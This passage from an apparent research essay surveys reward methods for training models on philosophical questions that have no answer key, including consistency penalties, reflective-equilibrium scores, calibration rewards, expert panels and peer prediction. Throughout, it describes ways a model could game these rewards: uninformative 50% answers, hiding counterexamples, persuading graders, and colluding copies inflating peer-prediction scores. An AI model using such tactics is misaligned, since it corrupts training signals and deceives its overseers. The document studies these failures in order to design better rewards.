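Graders should also stop when they can no longer judge reliably. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that, at some level, recognizing good philosophy may be no easier than producing it. In his discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai worries about AI systems that surpass people in most fields but lag behind in philosophy. He sees only a narrow way for people to stop in time, which requires the systems to realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters. A grader on the ladder would need the same self-knowledge, but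 the procedure doesn't reward it. Developers could start by including pairs of arguments that experts can't rank and rewarding a grader for declining to choose between them.

Another safeguard would be to test every generation on the same cases, chosen because people are already confident about the answers. A commenter on Forethought's site proposed this for Shulman's plan to choose rules of reasoning by their track record, and it would suit the ladder too. A second commenter objected that people also need to ask whether the rules a model follows are plausible in themselves, and that someone still has to decide which answers count as right. Such a test would catch a generation that had started to approve of torturing people for fun. But people are most confident about easy cases, and a model could get them all right while its judgement of hard ones got steadily worse.

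## Rewarding consistency and reflective equilibrium

Graders can miss a bad argument, and training then rewards it. A consistency check needs no grader or answer key, because some sets of answers can't all be right, even on questions that nobody can settle.

### A sure loss

Suppose one copy of a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that insects are conscious, and another copy gives 0.5 to the claim both that insects are conscious and that farming them is wrong. These probabilities are inconsistent, because the second claim can be true only if the first is, so it can't be more probable.

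Betting shows how large the mistake is. Imagine tickets that pay \$1 if a claim is true. Somebody with these credences should be willing to sell a ticket on A for \$0.40 and to buy a ticket on "A and B" for \$0.50. They are then \$0.10 down before anything else happens:

| What is true | Receives on "A and B" | Pays out on A | Total, including the \$0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | \$1 | \$1 | −\$0.10 |
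| Only A | \$0 | \$1 | −\$1.10 |
| Not A | \$0 | \$0 | −\$0.10 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. In practice nobody could settle a bet on whether insects are conscious, but the believer loses at least \$0.10 in every possible case.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, turns this loss into a penalty, which is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by trading at most one ticket in total:

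$$\mathrm{Inc}(q)=\max_{\sum_i|x_i|\le 1}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_i x_i\,(w_i-q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the model's credence in claim $i$, and $x_i$ is the number of tickets the trader buys on that claim (negative if the trader sells). In each logically possible case $w$, $w_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the insect example, the trader does best by trading half a ticket on each claim, which guarantees \$0.05. The penalty of 0.05 is also the smallest change that makes the credences consistent, since moving each by 0.05 makes both 0.45.

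That correction improves accuracy in every possible case, as measured by the sum of the squared errors on the two claims. The sum falls from 0.61 to 0.605 if A and B are both true, from 0.61 to 0.505 if only A is true, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if A is false. Moving inconsistent credences to the nearest consistent ones always reduces this sum. But it can make an individual credence less accurate, as it does here if A and B are both true and the credence in "A and B" drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

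### ACCoRD

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), the part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index that tests consistency, applies constraints such as P(A) ≥ P(A and B) to conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues had models generate nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types and ran them through an automated checker. They then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count toward the index. Each constraint applies to either the probabilities a model gives or its order of preference. A model could fail a preference constraint by preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

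In August 2026 the best models were still well below a perfect score, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when they would get close. The oldest model on their chart, GPT-4, refused to fully answer 18% of the items.

Cooper and colleagues say that we can't by default trust a model's reasoning about a set of questions it answers inconsistently. A high consistency score is less informative than a low one, because a model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would always satisfy P(A) ≥ P(A and B).

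A developer could train a model on the 13,400 or so constraints that nobody has checked by hand, and test it on the other 567. But some of the generated constraints may contain a philosophical assumption. For example, a constraint might require a model to be at least as confident that insects matter morally as that they are conscious. That seems reasonable to many people, but some philosophers deny that consciousness is enough for moral status. Penalizing violations of this constraint would push the model toward one side of that debate while appearing to teach it only logic.

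### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasting can test whether consistency goes along with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten kinds of check. One requires P(A) and P(not A) to add up to 1. Another requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

They also measured violations by a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a market where small differences matter more near 0 and 1. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $r$ to its not happening, the violation is

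$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,r}\right)$$

For $p=0.5$ and $r=0.6$, $V$ is about 0.01. For $p=0.89$ and $r=0.01$, the sum is also off by 0.1, but $V$ is about 0.057. This difference makes sense because a 1% risk and an 11% risk call for very different decisions, while risks of 50% and 60% often don't.

On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models then available, had a violation of at least 0.01 on 58% of the pairs that tested whether probabilities added up to 1. Across the models tested, less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score was 0.62 on these questions and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the check on conditional probabilities, and 0.60 and −0.36 for the check that probabilities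 add up to 1. The negative correlation means that, on the news questions, forecasters that did better on this check tended to be slightly less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. They had GPT-4o mini answer logically related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. This made it more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. The correlation between consistency and accuracy probably arose because stronger models are better at both. The theorem about squared errors doesn't contradict this result, because it covers the total error on all the related questions, so the error on the question someone actually asked can still grow.

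This experiment involved no training. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. They note that answering 50% to every question passes three of the ten checks.

### Training against the penalty

Dragonevskiy's experiments show this happening. They have a single author and have not been peer-reviewed, but he set the success criteria before each run and reported the failures. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions, with and without an added penalty for sure losses. The penalty applied when the model's credences in a claim and its negation didn't add up to 1, or when its credence in the same claim changed with the format of the question.

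On new claims, the median loss from negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But in two of the four runs with the penalty, the model's accuracy at chaining comparisons (if X is older than Y and Y is older than Z, is X older than Z?) fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a model could become consistent but useless by giving every claim a credence of 0.5, or by giving extreme credences that agreed with one another but no longer reflected whether the claims were true.

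He then added an *anchor*, a penalty for the squared error on claims whose truth was known, which mostly solved the problem. Over ten runs, average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty, and the average profit from changing the question's format fell from 0.116 to 0.041. The anchor alone left that profit at 0.137, so the reduction came from the sure-loss penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model was less stable. One of its four runs collapsed, though a small follow-up suggested that different settings would prevent this.

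Finding an anchor is the hard part in philosophy. Dragonevskiy notes that no trader can exploit a coherent flat-earther with logical bets, and a model could learn the correct lengths of rivers and still adopt a consistent but absurd theory of ethics. Developers could use some moral claims that nearly everyone accepts as anchors, but the reward would then depend on human judgement again, though only in a few easy cases.

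Dragonevskiy also proves a result that applies unusually well to philosophy. Suppose a collection of texts is by writers evenly divided over whether free will is compatible with determinism, and 80% of the texts in one style accept compatibility but only 20% of those in another do. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give compatibility a probability of 0.8 when asked in the first style and 0.2 when asked in the second. A trader could buy a ticket for \$0.20, sell one for \$0.80, and keep \$0.60 whether or not free will is compatible with determinism. A larger model trained to predict the same texts would give the same answers, because they correctly predict what each kind of author would write. A penalty for inconsistent answers across styles could change this, and applying it requires no opinion about free will.

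*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether language models should have to satisfy such norms at all, since their training data is incoherent and it is unclear what a model's credence is. This is a serious objection to calling an inconsistent model irrational. It matters less for training, because a model whose view of free will depends on how you phrase the question is a bad adviser, whether or not it has beliefs.

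Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson had offered a related explanation of inconsistency in 2022. Suppose three authors have these views:

| Author | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | true | true | true |
| Second | true | false | false |
| Third | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each simulated author is consistent, but a model that learns the majority view of each sentence from their simulated texts is not. Betz and Richardson reduced this inconsistency by having the model draw conclusions from its own beliefs, train on those conclusions, and repeat until its beliefs settled. According to *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), Betz and Richardson's work on coherence and belief updating used an artificial language, where it is always clear what follows from what.

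### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use coherence to produce training labels without any human judgements. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, takes a set of claims and looks for the "true" and "false" labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. It scores a labelled set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ by

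$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-\sum_{i,j}c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum measures how well the model $P_\theta$ can predict each label after seeing all the others, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The second sum counts contradictions, such as labelling both "critique 1 is better than critique 2" and "critique 2 is better than critique 1" as true. Without it, a program could get a high score by labelling everything "true".

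There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search works gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down, usually reject the change, and become stricter as the search continues.

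Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. On a test of common misconceptions, a model trained this way was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on the correct labels. For judging solutions to mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. For judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels, though it was worse at mathematics and code.

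The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the pretrained model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentions of the sun with good poetry.

In philosophy, rewarding consistency may favour labels that track a prominent but wrong idea. Labels that always favour the critique that identifies a real flaw would score well, but so might labels that always favour the more confident critique, because both sets are easy to predict and free of contradictions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in related methods. Given statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted them by political leaning even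 when the prompt was about accuracy. The paper didn't test Internal Coherence Maximization, but it included a method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political statements about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political statements intermediate scores, but none of the methods did this reliably. Overconfidence would be a serious fault in ethics, where "uncertain" is often the best label. Researchers could measure both problems by running the search on pairs of LMCA critiques and comparing its labels with expert ratings the search had not used.

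*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It shows that several methods, including a version of debate, come close to searching for the set of answers that is jointly most probable under a pretrained model. The paper's guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the pretrained model closely matches the process that produces the right answers. A close match is plausible for common misconceptions, because the internet contains plenty of corrections. For ethics, the guarantee gives us a coherent version of what people have written. For example, a model trained only on texts from ancient Greece would probably settle on a coherent view that permits slavery.

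### Reflective equilibrium as a score

Many incompatible moral theories are consistent, so philosophers usually ask for more than consistency. They propose a principle, compare it with their judgements about cases, and revise whichever seems less secure. As Carlsmith describes this process, intuitions get substantial but finite weight, so a philosopher can give some of them up, and a principle's simplicity and appeal also count. When principles and judgements fit and there is no reason to revise either, they are in *reflective equilibrium*, a term that John Rawls introduced in 1971.

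In 2021, Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of this process, which combines logic with optimization. It scores a set of judgements $C$ and a theory $T$, given the judgements $C_0$ that a person started with:

$$Z(C,T\mid C_0)=\alpha_A\,A(C,T)+\alpha_S\,S(T)+\alpha_F\,F(C\mid C_0)$$

$A$ is how well the theory accounts for the current judgements. $S$ is the theory's systematicity, roughly how much it explains with how few principles. $F$ is faithfulness to the starting judgements, and the three $\alpha$s are weights. The person chooses the best theory for their judgements, then the best judgements given that theory, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

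Suppose somebody begins with five judgements:

- You may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- You may not push someone in front of it to save the five.
- You may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her life.
- You may not break it to give her a bar of gold that is worth more to her than an unbroken arm.
- You must pull a drowning child out of a pond if it costs you only your shoes.

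The single principle "do whatever has the best results" gives the wrong answer, by this person's lights, on pushing and on the gold. Four separate principles could capture all five judgements. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $A$ be the share of current judgements that the theory captures, let $S$ be 1 divided by the number of principles, and let $F$ be the share of starting judgements that survive. These are simpler than the definitions in the formal model, and the weights are invented:

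| Position | $A$ | $S$ | $F$ | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, all judgements kept | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One principle, two judgements given up | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Four principles, all judgements kept | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

With the first weights, the person should adopt the single principle and accept that pushing is permissible. With the second, they should keep all their judgements and accept four principles. The model makes the disagreement precise but doesn't determine which weights are right. Some philosophers already disagree about utilitarianism largely because they weigh simplicity differently.

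The score has another weakness as a training reward. The formal model starts from a fixed list of sentences whose logical relations are known, but in an essay, somebody has to decide what the judgements are and how many principles the theory contains. The model being trained could join four principles with "and" and call them one, or avoid mentioning the cases that its theory gets wrong. A judge model would have to catch this, and would probably sometimes miss it.

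### The Counterexample Game

Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on a simple form of this back-and-forth in *The Counterexample Game*. The game starts with a short definition written by a philosopher, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." One copy of a model describes a case that the definition gets wrong, another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats. They used 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving.

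In the longest version, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the results. The accuracy of the definitions rose modestly over the first two rounds and then stopped improving. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95, and their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The repairs increasingly consisted of lists of special cases. In the formal model's terms, the definitions lost systematicity without fitting the cases any better.

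Bad counterexamples were probably part of the cause. Opus judged 48% of the models' counterexamples valid at the start and 9% at the end. Valid counterexamples should become rarer as a definition improves, but the models kept producing counterexamples and then revised definitions that didn't need it. When Opus played both roles, it found valid counterexamples more often, but its success rate also dropped, from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% after several rounds. Showing the models the whole history of the game made no difference.

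Opus was also too generous a judge. The two authors and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of Opus's counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Everyone accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player, since poker is a game even when the player isn't having fun. Opus also accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a game that a definition had wrongly excluded, but four of the five raters said it isn't a game. Opus supported its verdict by citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, an appeal to authority that would get no credit under the LMCA rubric.

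The human raters also disagreed among themselves, and Opus agreed with the majority about as well as they agreed with one another. But Opus erred mostly by accepting counterexamples that people rejected. When it accepted a counterexample, a given human rater rejected it 53% of the time, according to Drucker and Mahowald's figures. If a developer rewarded a model for finding counterexamples that Opus accepts, more than half of the reward would go to cases that a typical rater considers bad.

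The experiment doesn't show that philosophy by counterexample has to stall. It didn't include a comparison with people playing the same game, and philosophers have improved their accounts of causation over decades rather than in one short session. Opus, which scored the definitions for accuracy, may also have missed subtle improvements. For training, though, the results suggest stopping after about two rounds, penalizing long definitions, and having experts check counterexamples before a model revises its definition to handle them.

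### Coherence and truth

Even a model that reached reflective equilibrium perfectly could be wrong, because false judgements can fit together as well as true ones. Defenders of the method reply that it favours some starting points over others. Rawls wanted people to begin with *considered* judgements, made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. On this view, the faithfulness term connects the result to something credible, much as Dragonevskiy's anchor does. But Dragonevskiy's anchor consisted of known facts, while people disagree about how credible considered moral judgements are.

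The endpoint can also depend on where someone starts and how they proceed. In Carlsmith's example, two people who share a value system could extend its concepts to medical experiments on pigs in different ways and reach different verdicts, and there may be no fact about which extension is right. When Wen and colleagues started the Internal Coherence Maximization search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy on common misconceptions fell only moderately, because the search gradually corrected the labels. But the pretrained model had presumably learned one dominant concept of a misconception. Its training data includes many defences of both sides on animal experiments, so different starting labels might lead to different stable views. Developers could test this by running the search from several starting points. Even if the results agreed, that would be limited evidence, because every run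 would rely on the same pretrained model.

Some philosophers reject the method. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that our reluctance to push someone in front of a trolley is probably an evolved emotional reaction to violence at close quarters, and that a moral theory doesn't have to fit such reactions. If we followed him and deleted the judgements about pushing and the gold from the example, the single principle would score a perfect 1 whatever the weights. Jeff McMahan trusts intuitions about cases more than Singer does. He thinks they help us discover deeper principles, and that justification comes from those principles, not from the fit between principles and judgements.

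Norman Daniels answered this type of objection in 1979 by arguing that a *wide* reflective equilibrium includes background theories as well as principles and judgements. On this view, evidence that an intuition comes from a primitive emotion is one more thing to take into account, and Singer's argument is an example of the method. T. M. Scanlon goes further and says there is no real alternative, because anyone who rejects some intuitions has to rely on other judgements to do so. Singer's own principle that everyone's interests count equally, for example, must seem right to him on reflection.

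Singer does not object to reflective equilibrium if it is wide enough to let someone reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he says that it then stops being a distinctive method. In training, a program can compute a score for the narrow version once someone has listed the judgements, principles and weights. The wide version also requires someone to decide whether a theory about the origin of an intuition is a good reason to discard it, and no consistency check can decide that.

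## Rewarding credences on questions that never resolve

A model's credences can be perfectly consistent and still far too confident. Forecasters usually correct overconfidence by scoring each stated probability against the actual outcome. Philosophical questions have no outcomes to score against, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Why honesty pays when an answer arrives

Suppose a model thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and has to report a probability $q$. Under the Brier score, the squared error that many forecasting researchers use, it can expect a penalty of

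$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=(q-0.7)^2+0.21$$

The expected penalty is smallest when $q$ is 0.7, the model's real credence. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it from 0.21 to 0.25, and so does hedging to 0.5. Penalizing the plain distance between the report and the outcome would encourage lying, because the expected penalty would be $0.7-0.4q$, which is lowest when the model claims certainty. Statisticians call a rule *proper* if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is $\ln q$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is false.

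Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so models learn to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$, so the model should always give its best answer. An answer that is 70% likely to be right gets 0.49 on average, and one that is 40% likely gets 0.16. An absurd answer given with a confidence of 0 avoids any penalty but gets a reward of 0.

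The logarithmic score would not work in this formula. An answer given with an honest 40% confidence would earn about −0.27 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an absurd answer. The model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids this problem by having the model answer first and then training only the confidence it states.

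The table shows the calibration error in both experiments. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0.03 means an average gap of three percentage points.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original model | Rewarded for correctness only | Rewarded for confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | New questions of the same kind | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
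| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar tests, on average | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | New questions of the same kind | 0.35 | not tested | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 | not tested | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.28 | not tested | 0.29 |

The first two rows come from Damani and colleagues, and the other three from Bani-Harouni and colleagues. On familiar kinds of question, both methods removed nearly all the error with little effect on accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tried asking the ordinary reinforcement-learning model to reason about its uncertainty, but this lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, presents their reward as a drop-in replacement for the usual one.

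On unfamiliar questions, the results were mixed. The average gap was still large, at 21 percentage points, and on some of these tests the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 1. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error didn't improve, although the model got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

That second skill matters because a model can easily be calibrated without being informative. If a test pairs every claim with its negation, exactly half of the claims are true, so a model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated.

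### Hoping that calibration carries over

The simplest plan for philosophy is to train a model's confidence on questions with known answers and hope it stays calibrated on the rest. The drop from 0.46 to 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is some evidence for this plan. Part of the drop could come from the model lowering its confidence everywhere, which helps on any test where it was overconfident. But this doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on those tests.

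The source of the uncertainty may matter more than the subject. In two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, Damani and colleagues had removed at least one of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so a model could learn to lower its confidence when it noticed that information was missing. The Aunt Dahlia argument includes all the information a model needs, so a model that blames the wrong premise has misjudged the argument. It is unclear whether training on trivia teaches a model to suspect that it has made this kind of mistake.

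The alternative is to score the model against a substitute for the missing answer, such as a panel's verdict or a better forecaster's credence. A proper scoring rule still encourages honesty, but about the substitute. Under the Brier score, the model's best report is the value it expects the substitute to have on average. The substitute works only if that value equals the model's credence in the original claim.

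### Predicting a panel of experts

Suppose several experts will discuss a question and then agree on a credence $r$. The model states its own credence $q$ beforehand and receives a penalty of $(q-r)^2$. It can't have memorized $r$, since the experts haven't agreed on it yet.

This seems workable for judging critiques. The LMCA raters discussed 52 critiques for seven to eight hours and ended up with similar ratings. With four raters, the discussion took about 30 person-hours, or 35 person-minutes per critique, on top of the time spent on the first ratings.

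For the big questions, it matters a lot who is on the panel. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those they invited. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each answer:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box 31, two boxes 39, other 30 |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to save five people? | Push 22, don't push 56, other 22 |
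| Which kind of ethical theory is right? (several answers allowed) | Duties 32, consequences 31, virtues 37, other 18 |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes 59, no and we are free 19, no free will 11, other 11 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52, no 32, other 16 |

If a developer picked five philosophers at random from those who chose a side on Newcomb's problem, there would be about a 40% chance that most of them favoured one box, even though two boxes is the more popular answer. A few hours of discussion probably wouldn't change this much, since decades of published argument haven't settled the question. The model's reward would therefore depend largely on which philosophers the developer picked.

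A bigger panel would reduce the role of chance, but the model would then be learning the profession's opinion. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their results are a guide to what is true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

Rewarding a model for predicting experts' judgments also discourages original objections. A model in 1962 that had thought of Gettier's counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief should have had little confidence in the theory, but a panel that had never heard of such cases would have penalized it for this. The panel could learn from the model's argument if it saw the argument before deciding, but the model could then earn a higher reward by persuading the panel instead of predicting its judgment.

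Another problem is that a model can score well on evenly divided questions just by recognizing that experts disagree. If the panel's average credence is 0.56, a model that answers 0.5 receives a penalty of only 0.0036. Developers could include more questions on which experts lean heavily one way, but most of the training would then be on the questions where people need the least help.

### A forecaster who knows more

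Srinivasan, Karger and Chen looked for a substitute for the missing resolution that a forecaster can predict only by being honest. Suppose you are 40% confident that insects are conscious, and you expect a review of the evidence you will read next month to leave you either 70% or 20% confident. To be consistent, you must think there is a 40% chance that you will end up at 70%, because $0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.2=0.4$. If you expected the review to raise your confidence on average, you should already be more confident.

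Your own credence is also your best prediction of the credence of another person who starts from the same background beliefs as you and will know everything you know and more. A developer could try this with a single model by scoring its quick answers against the answers it gives after reading the best arguments on both sides. This would help if reading the arguments improves the model's judgement. But if a persuasive bad argument misleads the model, training would teach it to make the same mistake in its quick answers.

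*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) describes two ways a forecaster could still gain by lying. Suppose you are paid $r\ln q+(1-r)\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is your forecast and $r$ is the credence of the better-informed person. If you both report 50%, you get −0.69, and if you both report 90%, you get −0.33. So if the other person will see your forecast, you have a reason to exaggerate it to pull them toward certainty too. If they won't see it, you have a reason to shift your forecast toward what they would think without your information.

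Their solution is a market that closes at random:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and then gives a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the final forecast $r$ takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Each of the others gets paid for improving on the forecast before theirs:

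$$S=r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

A forecaster who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8, and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group that agreed to always answer 0.5 would earn nothing from doing so. The last few forecasters get the flat fee because an exaggerated forecast so close to the end could sway the final one. Everyone else is followed by several people with new information, so exaggerating has little effect on the final forecast.

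Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average payment and share the same starting beliefs, and they all know this about one another.
- Each of them has some private information about the question.
- Once the true answer is given, one forecaster's information reveals nothing about another's.

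The last assumption is plausible if each forecaster has run a separate experiment, but philosophers working on Newcomb's problem have mostly read the same papers, and a misleading argument in a famous paper will have misled many of them. A forecast also doesn't convey the argument behind it. In the theory, later forecasters can infer what someone knew from their forecast. But if someone raises the probability of a moral claim from 0.5 to 0.7 because of a new thought experiment, nobody else can reconstruct the thought experiment from the number or check whether it is any good. Forecasters could post their arguments too, but the market would then be much like a debate with many speakers, with the same opportunities for rhetoric.

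The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step and note that tests of related schemes have had mixed results.

### The truth serum

Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people by comparing their answers with other people's. Paying for agreement would be a bad way to do this, because everyone would guess the most popular answer. In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a better method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives their own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

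$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40% of people endorse an answer that people on average expected 25% to endorse, it scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)=\ln 1.6$, or about 0.47. If everyone had predicted exactly 25%, and so 75% for the only other answer, that answer would score $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or about −0.22. The minority answer does better because it is more common than people expected. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

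People expect to score best by answering honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose people who favour one box in Newcomb's problem expect 45% to agree with them, while people who favour two boxes expect only 30% to choose one. Someone who favours one box will think the average prediction for it is between 30% and 45%. Since they think the true share is 45%, they expect their answer to be surprisingly common, and so to score best. Someone who favours two boxes expects the same of their own answer, because they think 70% will agree with them and that the average prediction will be lower, since the other side predicts only 55%.

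This reasoning assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same opinion, and expect everyone else to be honest. Philosophers could supply both their own views and predictions of what others will say. In 2009, PhilPapers, which runs an online index of philosophy research, surveyed philosophers about their views and also asked 727 people to predict the results.

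The truth serum rewards people for saying what they think, whether or not it is true, so it addresses disposition, in Carlsmith's sense, more than capability. It could help with a model that praises an argument it recognizes as bad in order to please the reader, but a model that doesn't see the flaw would still honestly report that the argument is good.

### Peer prediction between language models

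Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to long written answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, here called the predictor, estimates how probable one of these answers, $A_t$, is. It then reads another model's answer, $A_s$, and estimates again. The answer $A_s$ earns

$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.02 to 0.05, the reward is about 0.92. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess others' mistakes, while someone who is confused can't predict what a better-informed person will write.

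To test this as a reward, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. This training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. Rewards from an ordinary judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

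That is an impressive result for such a weak supervisor, but the same training had little effect on the accuracy of a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive. Like the truth serum, the method elicited existing knowledge, and there is no evidence yet that it can improve a model's reasoning.

The results by subject are discouraging for philosophy. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy on questions with known answers. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 across science and technical subjects, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that models' starting beliefs may differ more outside the sciences, which would weaken the method.

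The choice of predictor also matters a lot. In one comparison, scores from a predictor with half a billion parameters correlated with correctness at 0.19, while scores from one with 7 billion correlated at −0.16. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best. In philosophy, a developer would have to choose a predictor by its performance in other subjects, and performance evidently varies a lot by subject.

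### Can copies of one model check each other?

The training experiment used four copies of the same model, one with instructions to deceive. Copies share the same starting beliefs, as the theory assumes, so in this respect they fit it better than people do.

Copies of a model also share the same mistakes. The theory counts an answer as honest if it is what the participant would say privately, so it doesn't penalize a mistake that every copy sincerely makes. If most copies think that the hidden "ought" in the Aunt Dahlia argument is in the first premise, one copy's wrong answer predicts the others' answers very well. These shared mistakes would also violate the independence assumption in a self-resolving market. Sampling several answers from one model provides some variety, but no new evidence about where the "ought" is.

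Collusion is a greater danger with copies of a model than with people. An equilibrium guarantees only that no participant can gain by changing its behaviour *alone*, and Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover collusion. If all the participants are copies of one model, training changes them all at once. Suppose they all start their answers with the same bizarre sentence. The predictor assigns that sentence a very low probability before seeing another copy's answer and a high probability afterwards, so every copy gets a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of answers, which gave the model little chance to discover tricks like this, but it would have many more chances over repeated rounds of reinforcement learning.

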